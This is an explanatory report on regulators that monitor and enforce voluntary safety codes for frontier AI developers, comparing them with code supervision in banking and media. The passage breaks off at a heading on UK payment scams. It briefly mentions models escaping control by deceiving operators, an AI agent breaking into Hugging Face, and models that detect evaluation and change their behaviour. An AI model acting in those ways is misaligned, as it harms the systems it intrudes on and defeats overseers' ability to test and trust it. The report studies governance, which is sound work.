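# Regulators that monitor and enforce voluntary codes of conduct for frontier AI developers

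## What is a voluntary code for frontier AI, and what does it mean to enforce one?

A voluntary code for frontier AI is a published set of safety commitments that a company may join or decline without breaking the law. A company that publicly joins a code is called a signatory. The codes are for frontier AI developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Mistral AI in France. An AI model is software that learns its abilities from large amounts of data, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions written by a programmer. The most capable models write text and computer code, and they increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

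Developers do not fully know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, so most codes centre on testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four things testers should look for: abilities that would help someone commit cyber-crime or acquire weapons, wider effects on society such as manipulation, safeguards that a determined user can break, and a tendency to escape human control, for instance by deceiving operators. "Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities that would help a person do severe harm or help a model escape control.

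Many codes rely on a safety framework, a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The 16 organisations that first joined the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) each promised to publish one, and they agreed on what it should contain. The developer sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer then assesses how close a model comes to each threshold, explains which safeguards would keep the risk below it, and says what it will do if they fall short. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, though the governments asked for input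 from "trusted actors".

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Britain's opened in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government said from the start that its institute was "not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. A code regulator, by contrast, checks whether signatories keep a code and acts when they do not.

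### The main codes

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release. The Seoul commitments followed ten months later. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many different tasks. In September 2026 six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It appears to be the same document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) dates to 29 September and attributes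 to the same six signatories.

| Code | Date | Parties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No named body |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 organisations at first; more by February 2025 | No named body; companies report on themselves |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | 21 companies on the European Commission's list; xAI for one chapter only | The European AI Office, part of the Commission |
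| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Outside evaluators and a board-level committee; no public body |

Developers continue to sign new codes. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an objection from the French group CeSIA that the text lacks effective means of enforcement. In early December, several of the same firms accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

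Meta joined all three codes in the table that lack a public checker. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had not signed the EU code by the end of July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it, so some companies are willing to join a code that can be enforced. The EU code also covers copyright and documentation, which are separate reasons for a company to hesitate. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two.

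### How anyone can enforce something voluntary

A code can be both voluntary and enforced in two ordinary ways. In the first, developers choose whether to join, but those who join must keep their commitments. Leases work this way, since nobody has to sign one, but a tenant who has signed owes the rent. A legislature could treat safety codes the same way by letting developers stay out and giving an authority power over those who sign.

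A voluntary code can also be one optional way to meet a legal duty, as it is in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce certain severe risks whether or not they sign the code, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they have done so. Those that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024).

The two arrangements differ when a company wants to leave. A signatory may withdraw from the EU code at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The company keeps its duty after withdrawing but has to prove compliance in a different way. Where the signature is the only source of the obligation, a company that can leave without notice has promised little, so a regulator would need a rule on notice or the consequences of leaving.

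A regulator would also have to settle which text it enforces. A signatory to the Seoul commitments has promised to have a framework, and the framework contains promises of its own. The commitments, as published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, allow companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A developer could therefore drop a test from its framework, give its reasons, and still comply with the code. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight numbered commitments, and somebody would have to decide what was appropriate before finding anyone in breach.

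### Five degrees of bindingness

Between a press release and an Act of Parliament there is a range of arrangements, and five degrees cover most of it:

1. a bare pledge;
2. a pledge that someone monitors;
3. a pledge that is enforceable under general law;
4. a code that a regulator has approved, with a statutory backstop;
5. a statutory duty.

A statutory backstop is a binding rule or power that applies if companies refuse or break a code, or if an authority judges the code inadequate. The differences are easiest to see with a single promise: "we test each model for dangerous capabilities before release".

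When a code is a bare pledge, only the company and its staff know whether the promised tests took place. Everyone else depends on what the company publishes, and a published score does not show how thorough a test was or whether it came before the release. The 2023 White House signatories promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, but the UK government observed later that year that outsiders had no way to verify the results of tests inside the companies. Leaks sometimes provide information that companies have not published. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, drawing on internal emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing of a model, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. When a breach becomes public, customers can leave, employees can resign and journalists can write about it, but no authority can act on the broken promise itself.

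Under a **monitored pledge**, an outsider examines the company's conduct and reports on it. The monitor may be a safety institute, a campaign group, or a firm that carries out a third-party audit, meaning a check of a developer's claims by an outside organisation with access to non-public evidence. What the monitor learns depends on how much access the company gives it, and what kind. An institute that tests a model learns what the model can do, but it would need the developer's dated records to learn whether the developer ran its own tests before release. If the monitor discovers a breach, it can publish the fact or warn ministers, and the company can respond by withdrawing the monitor's access.

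The Joint Commitment falls between a bare pledge and a monitored one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, counts "four layers of controls and auditing" in the one-page text, including outside evaluators and board oversight. But the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding".

A voluntary pledge may be enforceable under general laws that don't mention AI. Many countries forbid businesses to mislead their customers, and securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. If a developer says "we test each model", an agency or a court could treat that as a statement of fact, demand the company's records, and penalise the company if the statement was false. Checking the claim then doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, although somebody must first have grounds for suspicion. In some cases, a customer or shareholder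 who lost money can also sue.

The law on misleading statements works best against developers that lie. If a developer truthfully announces that it will stop testing, this law gives nobody a way to make it resume. General law can also address harm regardless of what a developer promised. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. A class action over the incident alleges, among other things, a breach of California's law on unauthorised access to computers, and that claim does not depend on OpenAI having signed any code. Much also depends on whether an agency wants to act. Duball noticed that when Trump named the bodies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency.

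The EU code is the working example of an approved code backed by statute. A signatory must explain to the AI Office how it assesses risk. If the explanation is unconvincing, the AI Office can demand documents or ask for access to the model and evaluate it. The Commission lists the remaining powers in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*: it can require a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office has begun to use the mildest of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

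Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may also issue its own common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. An industry that weakens its commitments therefore risks being subject to rules it did not help write.

Under a statutory duty, Parliament or Congress requires by law that every developer above some size or level of capability test its models before release. Developers don't sign up to the duty, and they can escape it only by leaving the market. The law can also compel them to report their test results, so the regulator doesn't have to seek those out. The regulator can act against any developer in scope, including one that has never joined a code.

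A legal duty can still be weak in practice. Soares explains that the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. During that year, a developer that ignored its duty to assess severe risks would have broken the law, and the AI Office could have done little more than talk to it. Statutes are also slow to change, which is the usual argument for leaving the detail to a code. The EU put the general duty in the Act and the methods in the code, which the AI Office must review at least every two years.

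### The four jobs of a regulator

The word "regulator" covers four jobs that different bodies can do: writing the code, checking conduct, judging breaches and imposing sanctions.

Whoever writes the code has to decide what the promise about testing means, including whether an updated version counts as a new model and whether giving a model to the company's own staff counts as a release. Checking whether a developer kept the promise requires people who can read test logs and repeat an experiment. Suppose a developer ran its tests but cut them from three weeks to four days because a rival was about to launch. An engineer can establish that this happened, but someone then has to judge whether it was a breach. Imposing a sanction requires legal authority and usually a right of appeal for the company.

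Having one body draft, monitor and enforce a code saves time and money, and lets the people who find a problem act on it. But if the body drafted a vague rule, it also decides what the rule meant. Its inspectors may also have to fine a company whose cooperation they depend on.

In the EU, independent experts wrote the code, the Commission and a board of member-state representatives assessed it, and the AI Office checks conduct. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can impose fines. AISI does some of the checking by testing models, but has no part in judging or sanctions. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds or runs, may do all four jobs for its own members, sometimes under a public regulator. In co-regulation, the industry writes the code and a public authority approves it, supervises it or can replace it. The Joint Commitment provides for checking by outside evaluators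 and company boards, but the White House has named nobody to judge or punish breaches.

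## Do developers keep their commitments when nobody enforces them?

The fullest evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments, for which the government set up no monitoring. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed, and the average score was 53%. The scores are based on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so they describe conduct before the EU's duties applied and well before the Joint Commitment.

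### How companies did on the White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies made essentially the same ones that September, followed by Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models before release, which means attacking or misusing them on purpose to find weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could use to run it. They would reward outsiders who report flaws and mark AI-generated sound and images so people can recognise them. Finally, they promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

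None of these promises came with a test of whether a company had kept it. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its own models, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the testing covers all the risk areas the White House listed. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and backed every score with a quotation from a company document. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

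OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies scored between 13% and 53%, with Apple last. Results also varied widely between commitments.

| White House commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
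| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero for weight security in one place and full marks in another.

The 92% score for marking content overstates compliance. Half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those received the points because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment. Without the four indicators on marking, the overall average falls to about 47%.

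Most later codes centre on testing, but the companies had published little evidence of it. Seven of the 16 companies had published evidence of red-teaming their own models, and five had reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered all the listed risk areas.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. A company that scored zero for weight security may therefore have done real work on it. Unpublished work is a less plausible explanation for the eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

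High scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The researchers relied on the companies' documents and did not inspect their internal practices, so a developer could raise its score by writing more. They gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

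Scores taken on a single date also cannot show whether signing changed anything. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Members averaged 74% and the rest 41%. The companies that signed first also did better than later signatories, but this comparison largely repeats the previous one, because six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the behavior that earned these scores might have happened without a pledge.

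The wording of the White House commitments would make it hard to find a company in breach even with full access to its records. The July 2023 text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer that trailed its rivals could have kept releasing new models without any of the promises applying. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which brought more releases into scope. Some commitments still suited certain signatories badly. For example, the promise to protect model weights meant little for companies that develop few or no models.

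### The companies' own accounts

Several companies have published statements on how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these statements. Meta counted publishing material about its models' abilities and limits as information sharing. The researchers counted this as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only where a company shared something not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that these covered its AI systems.

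These are disputes about what the White House text means, and neither company's reading was obviously absurd. The text allowed both readings, and nobody had the authority to choose between them.

In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article in MIT Technology Review gave more evidence of work on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, public reporting and reports from outsiders. Her findings broadly match the later scores, though they rest on brief answers from the companies themselves.

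Anthropic has explained its conduct more than most developers have, with a page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each. Anthropic still judges its own performance, but the page gives outsiders specific claims to examine. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for every code, such as a report six months after signing on what the company did and whether it would have done it anyway.

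### The Seoul frameworks

In the Seoul commitments, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anyone can check whether and when a developer published one. Checking whether a particular release complied with the framework is much harder, partly because the developer may have revised the framework in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues list the Seoul signatories but did not score them on their Seoul promises. Nine of the 16 original signatories had also signed the White House commitments, and they scored between 37% and 83% on those. The study did not score the other seven, which include xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. These may help its members comply, but they are guidance from the members' own association.

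### The Joint Commitment and what followed

The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 provides for somebody to check whether the companies comply, which the 2023 commitments did not. President Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not join.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of controls and audits. For nine weeks the four layers had no dates attached. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs, and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,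 set out the deadlines.

| Layer | Promise of September 2026 | Timetable of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
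| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The timetable sets firmer deadlines for appointments than for results. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "aim" to hold the board meeting that will review compliance. None of the dates had arrived when the White House published them, so it is too early to tell whether the signatories are keeping to the accord.

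The audit may be narrow. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so some companies could set stricter ones than others. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which could eventually give auditors a shared basis for assessment.

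Another gap is that the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for sending them to the government or the public. If Wang and colleagues repeated their exercise in 2027, they might find an announcement naming each auditor but little about what the auditor found. The layers also include nothing like the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce enough.

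Duball reports that Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing", and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that he said AI firms should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline under this "morally binding" accord will face embarrassment and perhaps an uncomfortable meeting with the task force. That pressure may have some value, because a reporter can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, a question that would not have been useful in October.

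### Whether unenforced codes do any good

Supporters of such codes argue that they spread good practice and show lawmakers what is feasible. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Wang and colleagues criticise how the White House designed its commitments, but accept that voluntary codes can let companies try out different methods, aim at something other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

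Some of their findings support this view. Each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so other developers could adopt the same measures. Most of the companies that make audio or image models follow a common technical standard for labelling content, and six of the eight sit on the committee that steers it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that allowed the American AI safety institute, CAISI's predecessor, to test their models directly. Governments have also written better codes over time. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent gave companies different duties depending on their business, unlike the 2023 text.

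The evidence that voluntary codes prepare the way for law is weaker in the United States. The 2023 signatories agreed to follow their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and "elusive" consensus had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. A plan for a self-regulatory organisation has also stalled. According to the Joint Commitment, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", but neither statement commits anyone to a bill.

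Critics object that unenforced codes let companies set their own duties, decide what those duties mean and change them when they become inconvenient. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to a model based on nuclear inspection. Rost considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest of the six in institutional design. Under Rost's three-part test of accountability, outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. The American medical device regulator meets all three requirements because it publishes its decisions, questions manufacturers before advisory committees and can withdraw a product from sale.

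The White House commitments of 2023 met the first part of that test in places and barely met the other two. Under the Joint Commitment, a board committee can demand explanations and order repairs. This is progress inside the company, but nobody outside it has either power. Rost's ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot show why oversight of frontier models is weak. The models may be hard to oversee, or the companies may have designed weak commitments. Rost also argues that greater openness would not fully solve the problem, because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

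The disagreements over Meta and Salesforce are the clearest support for the critics, since each company announced that it had met a promise on terms it chose itself. Signing could also become a substitute for acting, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the impression of significant change where there has been none. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on 4 December, before the first deadline under the Joint Commitment had passed.

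Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, blames competition. In his view, developers race each other, the public is harmed by their unsafe decisions, and only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce that harm. The White House scores are not a direct test of that explanation, but they match the companies' interests fairly closely. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, yet only two could show that they had shared anything non-public with the government. If that pattern holds for later codes, a regulator would add least where keeping a promise also helps market the product, and most where keeping it costs money and customers cannot tell whether it was kept.

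## How have public regulators supervised voluntary codes in other industries?

Public regulators have supervised voluntary codes in banking, payments and online media, in one case for more than twenty years. Five cases from Canada, Australia, the EU and the UK cover most of the range from pledges that a regulator monitors to codes backed by statutory powers. Some of these regulators could do little more than publish their findings, while others could fine companies or replace a weak code with a binding rule.

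### Canada: a duty to monitor, but no power to fine

The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) supervises how banks treat their customers. Under the *Financial Consumer Agency of Canada Act* (2001), it must also monitor the voluntary codes that financial institutions have adopted and any public commitments they have made to protect customers. Its commissioner may carry out any review she considers necessary for this. Parliament later extended this monitoring to payment card networks. FCAC's *Codes of conduct* lists codes on subjects such as banking services for older people and information about repaying a mortgage early.

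The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) mostly uses the same monitoring tools for codes as for laws. According to its *Supervision Framework* (2018), FCAC staff read internal documents, interview employees, visit offices and compare firms in industry-wide reviews. Firms have to report their own compliance problems, and FCAC can compel an answer from a firm that responds inadequately. The regulated firms pay for most of this through annual fees. In 2024–25, FCAC spent C$12.3 million on supervision and enforcement, with 75 full-time staff covering more than 300 firms.

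A bank that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to C$10 million, and the commissioner normally has to publish its name. *Royal Bank of Canada ordered to pay $4.25M penalty for consumer violation* (Thompson, 2026) reports one such case under the Bank Act. A bank that breaks a code instead receives a Notice of Non-Compliance, which carries no fine, and the commissioner has no authority to name the bank. A commissioner blurred this distinction when she told members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that FCAC "might level a fee" against a bank that departs from the code.

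The framework does allow fines indirectly. FCAC can require a firm that has broken a code to sign a compliance agreement, which is a written plan for fixing the problem, and can penalise the firm if it breaks that agreement. Similarly, the Act lets FCAC sign an agreement with a card network on the information the network will provide, and lets the government make breaches of that agreement punishable. A frontier AI regulator could adapt this approach by keeping the code voluntary but asking each signatory for a binding agreement on access to records.

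In 2003 a bank renewed a public commitment to offer a basic account for no more than C$4 a month. The following summer, staff at the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) were collecting prices for a consumer guide when they noticed that the bank charged extra for online transactions, which pushed the cost above the limit. No customer had complained to the agency. According to FCAC's *Decision #19744-463Q205*, the commissioner confirmed the breach without imposing a fine, and the bank changed its fees.

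The other decision, from 2017, concerned the code for credit and debit cards. For about three years, payment processors had sent merchants monthly statements with incorrect information about some transactions. The card network accepted that this broke the code, but argued that it had taken reasonable measures and was not responsible for the processors' mistakes. The commissioner found its preventive monitoring lacking, according to *FCAC Publishes First Decision Regarding Non-Compliance With Code Of Conduct* (2017), a commentary by the law firm Blakes. She took no further action because this was the first case of its kind. FCAC afterwards told card networks to look for breaches themselves, report them promptly and keep evidence of what they had done, according to an official's other testimony on openparliament.ca.

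According to Blakes, one reason card networks take the code seriously is that the government can use the Payment Card Networks Act at any time to make the code's requirements compulsory. The industry therefore regards the Act as an "axe".

It is hard to tell how well Canadian firms keep their codes overall, because the figures in FCAC's *Annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) don't separate codes from laws. The report lists 392 compliance issues reported by firms, 190 notices of breach and three notices of violation, and 99% of supervisory actions led to a correction. In 2006 FCAC still described annual reports to Parliament on compliance with codes and commitments. The current Act requires the yearly report to cover compliance with the law only.

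Firms continue to join voluntary codes. By March 2025, thirteen banks, including the six largest, had signed an improved commitment on low-cost accounts. They had until that December to implement it.

The Canadian record suggests that firms will often correct a breach without being fined for it. However, FCAC already supervises the same firms under binding law, so a bank that ignored it over a code would antagonize an agency that could fine it for other breaches. A frontier AI regulator with no other powers would not have that advantage. It would also find it harder to keep firms that breach a code anonymous, because only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, while Canada has 78 federally regulated banks.

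### Australia's disinformation code and the departure of X

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's media regulator, oversees a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation. The industry association Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) administers it. ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation* lists eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch.

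The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has no formal power to demand information from the digital platforms that signed the voluntary code or to penalise a breach. The signatories publish annual transparency reports, and ACMA assesses them, asks for more information and reports to the government. ACMA's *Third report to government on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements* (2024) includes a report card on each signatory and a draft framework for measuring performance.

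When it released its third report, ACMA (2024) complained that the companies' reports lacked consistent Australian data and performance indicators, so Australians "cannot be confident that platforms are delivering on code commitments". In its fourth report a year later, when the code was more than four years old, ACMA (2025) credited most signatories with modest improvements.

Only DIGI can impose a real sanction, which is to remove a company from the code. It did this to X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. On 26 September, less than three weeks before Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, a campaign group noticed that X's users could no longer report political misinformation. The group tried to contact X the next day, according to Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, and complained to DIGI in October. An independent complaints committee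 upheld the complaint and revoked X's signatory status. iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* reports that DIGI stressed its finding concerned only the missing reporting tool, not any content on X.

Removal had little visible effect on X. The company never formally responded to the decision or answered ACMA's enquiries about it, according to InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again*. In April 2024, ACMA asked platforms how they were dealing with misinformation about knife attacks at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction and a church in Wakeley. X supplied no information, while almost all the others supplied some, though it was patchy.

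Expulsion also released X from its promise to publish transparency reports, which removed the platform ACMA was most worried about from the only system for monitoring it. The same could happen under a frontier AI code if expulsion is the heaviest sanction, because a developer that no longer cares about membership can break its promises, be expelled and continue as before.

In 2021 ACMA had already recommended that the government let it gather information, register and enforce industry codes, and set its own standards (ACMA, 2024). The government introduced a bill in 2024 that would have allowed ACMA to gather information, require record-keeping, register codes and set standards (Parliament of Australia). Opponents considered the bill a threat to free speech, although no government had proposed letting ACMA remove particular posts. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024 because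 it could not find enough votes in the Senate.

A plan to start with a voluntary code and add powers later can therefore stall for years. ACMA published its assessments throughout, and they gave the government good reasons to act, but the government lacked the parliamentary majority to add the powers.

### The eSafety Commissioner: register the code or replace it

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, already has most of what ACMA asked for. She oversees rules on harmful online content under the Online Safety Act 2021. Industry associations draft a code for each of eight parts of the online industry, including social media, search engines, app stores and device makers. The commissioner then decides whether each draft contains the "appropriate community safeguards" that section 140 of the Act requires.

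If the commissioner is satisfied with a code, she registers it and it becomes enforceable. If not, she can refuse it and write a binding industry standard herself after a public consultation. Companies have a large say over the rules, but they can't opt out of a registered code. The commissioner can investigate breaches, seek injunctions and pursue fines of almost A$700,000 a day for continuing breaches, according to an announcement carried by Medianet (2023).

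The first drafts covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. In June 2023 Inman Grant registered five of the eight codes and refused two because, according to eSafety (2023), they did not meet section 140. One of these covered "designated internet services", a category that includes apps, websites and file storage such as Apple's iCloud. The other covered "relevant electronic services", which eSafety described as dating sites, online games and messaging.

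Australia's eSafety Commissioner delayed her decision on the search engine code so that the code could address the recent rise of generative AI, InnovationAus' *Online safety tsar rejects two industry codes* reported. By November she had registered that code, the sixth, and published draft standards for the two remaining sectors. The draft standards also addressed synthetic abuse material made with generative AI, according to a second Medianet release (2023).

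The eSafety Commissioner registered the final standards in June 2024, about a year after refusing the codes. According to eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content*, the standards apply to some generative AI services that lack controls against producing material such as synthetic child sexual exploitation. These services may include apps that create fake nude images. A frontier AI developer can release several models in a year, so a similar regulator would probably need a temporary rule to cover that period.

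Communications Alliance (2023), one of the associations behind the drafts, welcomed the registration of five codes as recognition of their safeguards. But Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected to the plan for standards. It warned in *What are the RES & DIS codes and why do they matter* that companies would have to scan emails, online photos and cloud storage for illegal material. The power to replace a code can therefore produce rules stricter than the industry wanted that also worry people outside it.

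The commissioner eventually registered every code in a second set, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children. She first registered three, covering search engines, hosting and internet providers. eSafety announced that she had asked for further safety commitments on the others, including those for the two categories whose drafts she had refused in 2023. She registered the remaining codes in September 2025, and the industry associations welcomed the decision in *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025).

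The refusals of 2023 most likely made the threat of a standard believable, which gave the associations good reason to offer more. The associations had also gained experience of the process, and the second set of codes dealt with a different kind of content. The registrations are evidence of what the industry agreed to do, but not of how many services follow the codes.

### The EU: from a pledge to a benchmark

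According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a self-regulatory pledge by online platforms, advertisers and others, and the signatories strengthened it in 2022 so that the EU could recognise it under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The code now has 43 commitments and 128 specific measures on subjects such as keeping advertising money away from disinformation, according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*.

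The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework on 1 July 2025. Under the DSA, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce certain risks to society, whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the Commission may treat full adherence to the code as an appropriate way of reducing the risk, and it will use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform complies with the law. The large platforms already have to pay for an independent audit every year, and for signatories the audit now includes their commitments under the code.

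Breaking a commitment makes it harder for a platform to show that it has dealt with disinformation as the DSA requires. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but a broken commitment still does not lead directly to a fine. The EU later used much the same design for its code on general-purpose AI.

X had left the code in May 2023, while it was still only a pledge. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that all the other major platforms agreed to the new status when the Commission announced it in February 2025, so the prospect of audits did not drive them away. X remained subject to the DSA after leaving, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over its blue tick marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The fine did not punish X for leaving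 the code, but it shows that the Commission could still enforce a law against X, whereas ACMA in Australia had no law to fall back on once X had gone.

There is less evidence on whether platforms comply with the code. The code was more than six years old when it was recognised, yet IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signatories were still asked to develop their rapid response system and start using the "structural indicators", which are supposed to measure how much disinformation circulates and whether the code is helping.

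Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and other signatories have published their first reports since the code was recognised, covering July to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the contents as measures that signatories "say they are taking". The audits should eventually make it possible to check those accounts, but so far the EU case is better evidence that companies will accept a stronger code than that they will obey it.

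### The UK: refunds for victims of payment scams

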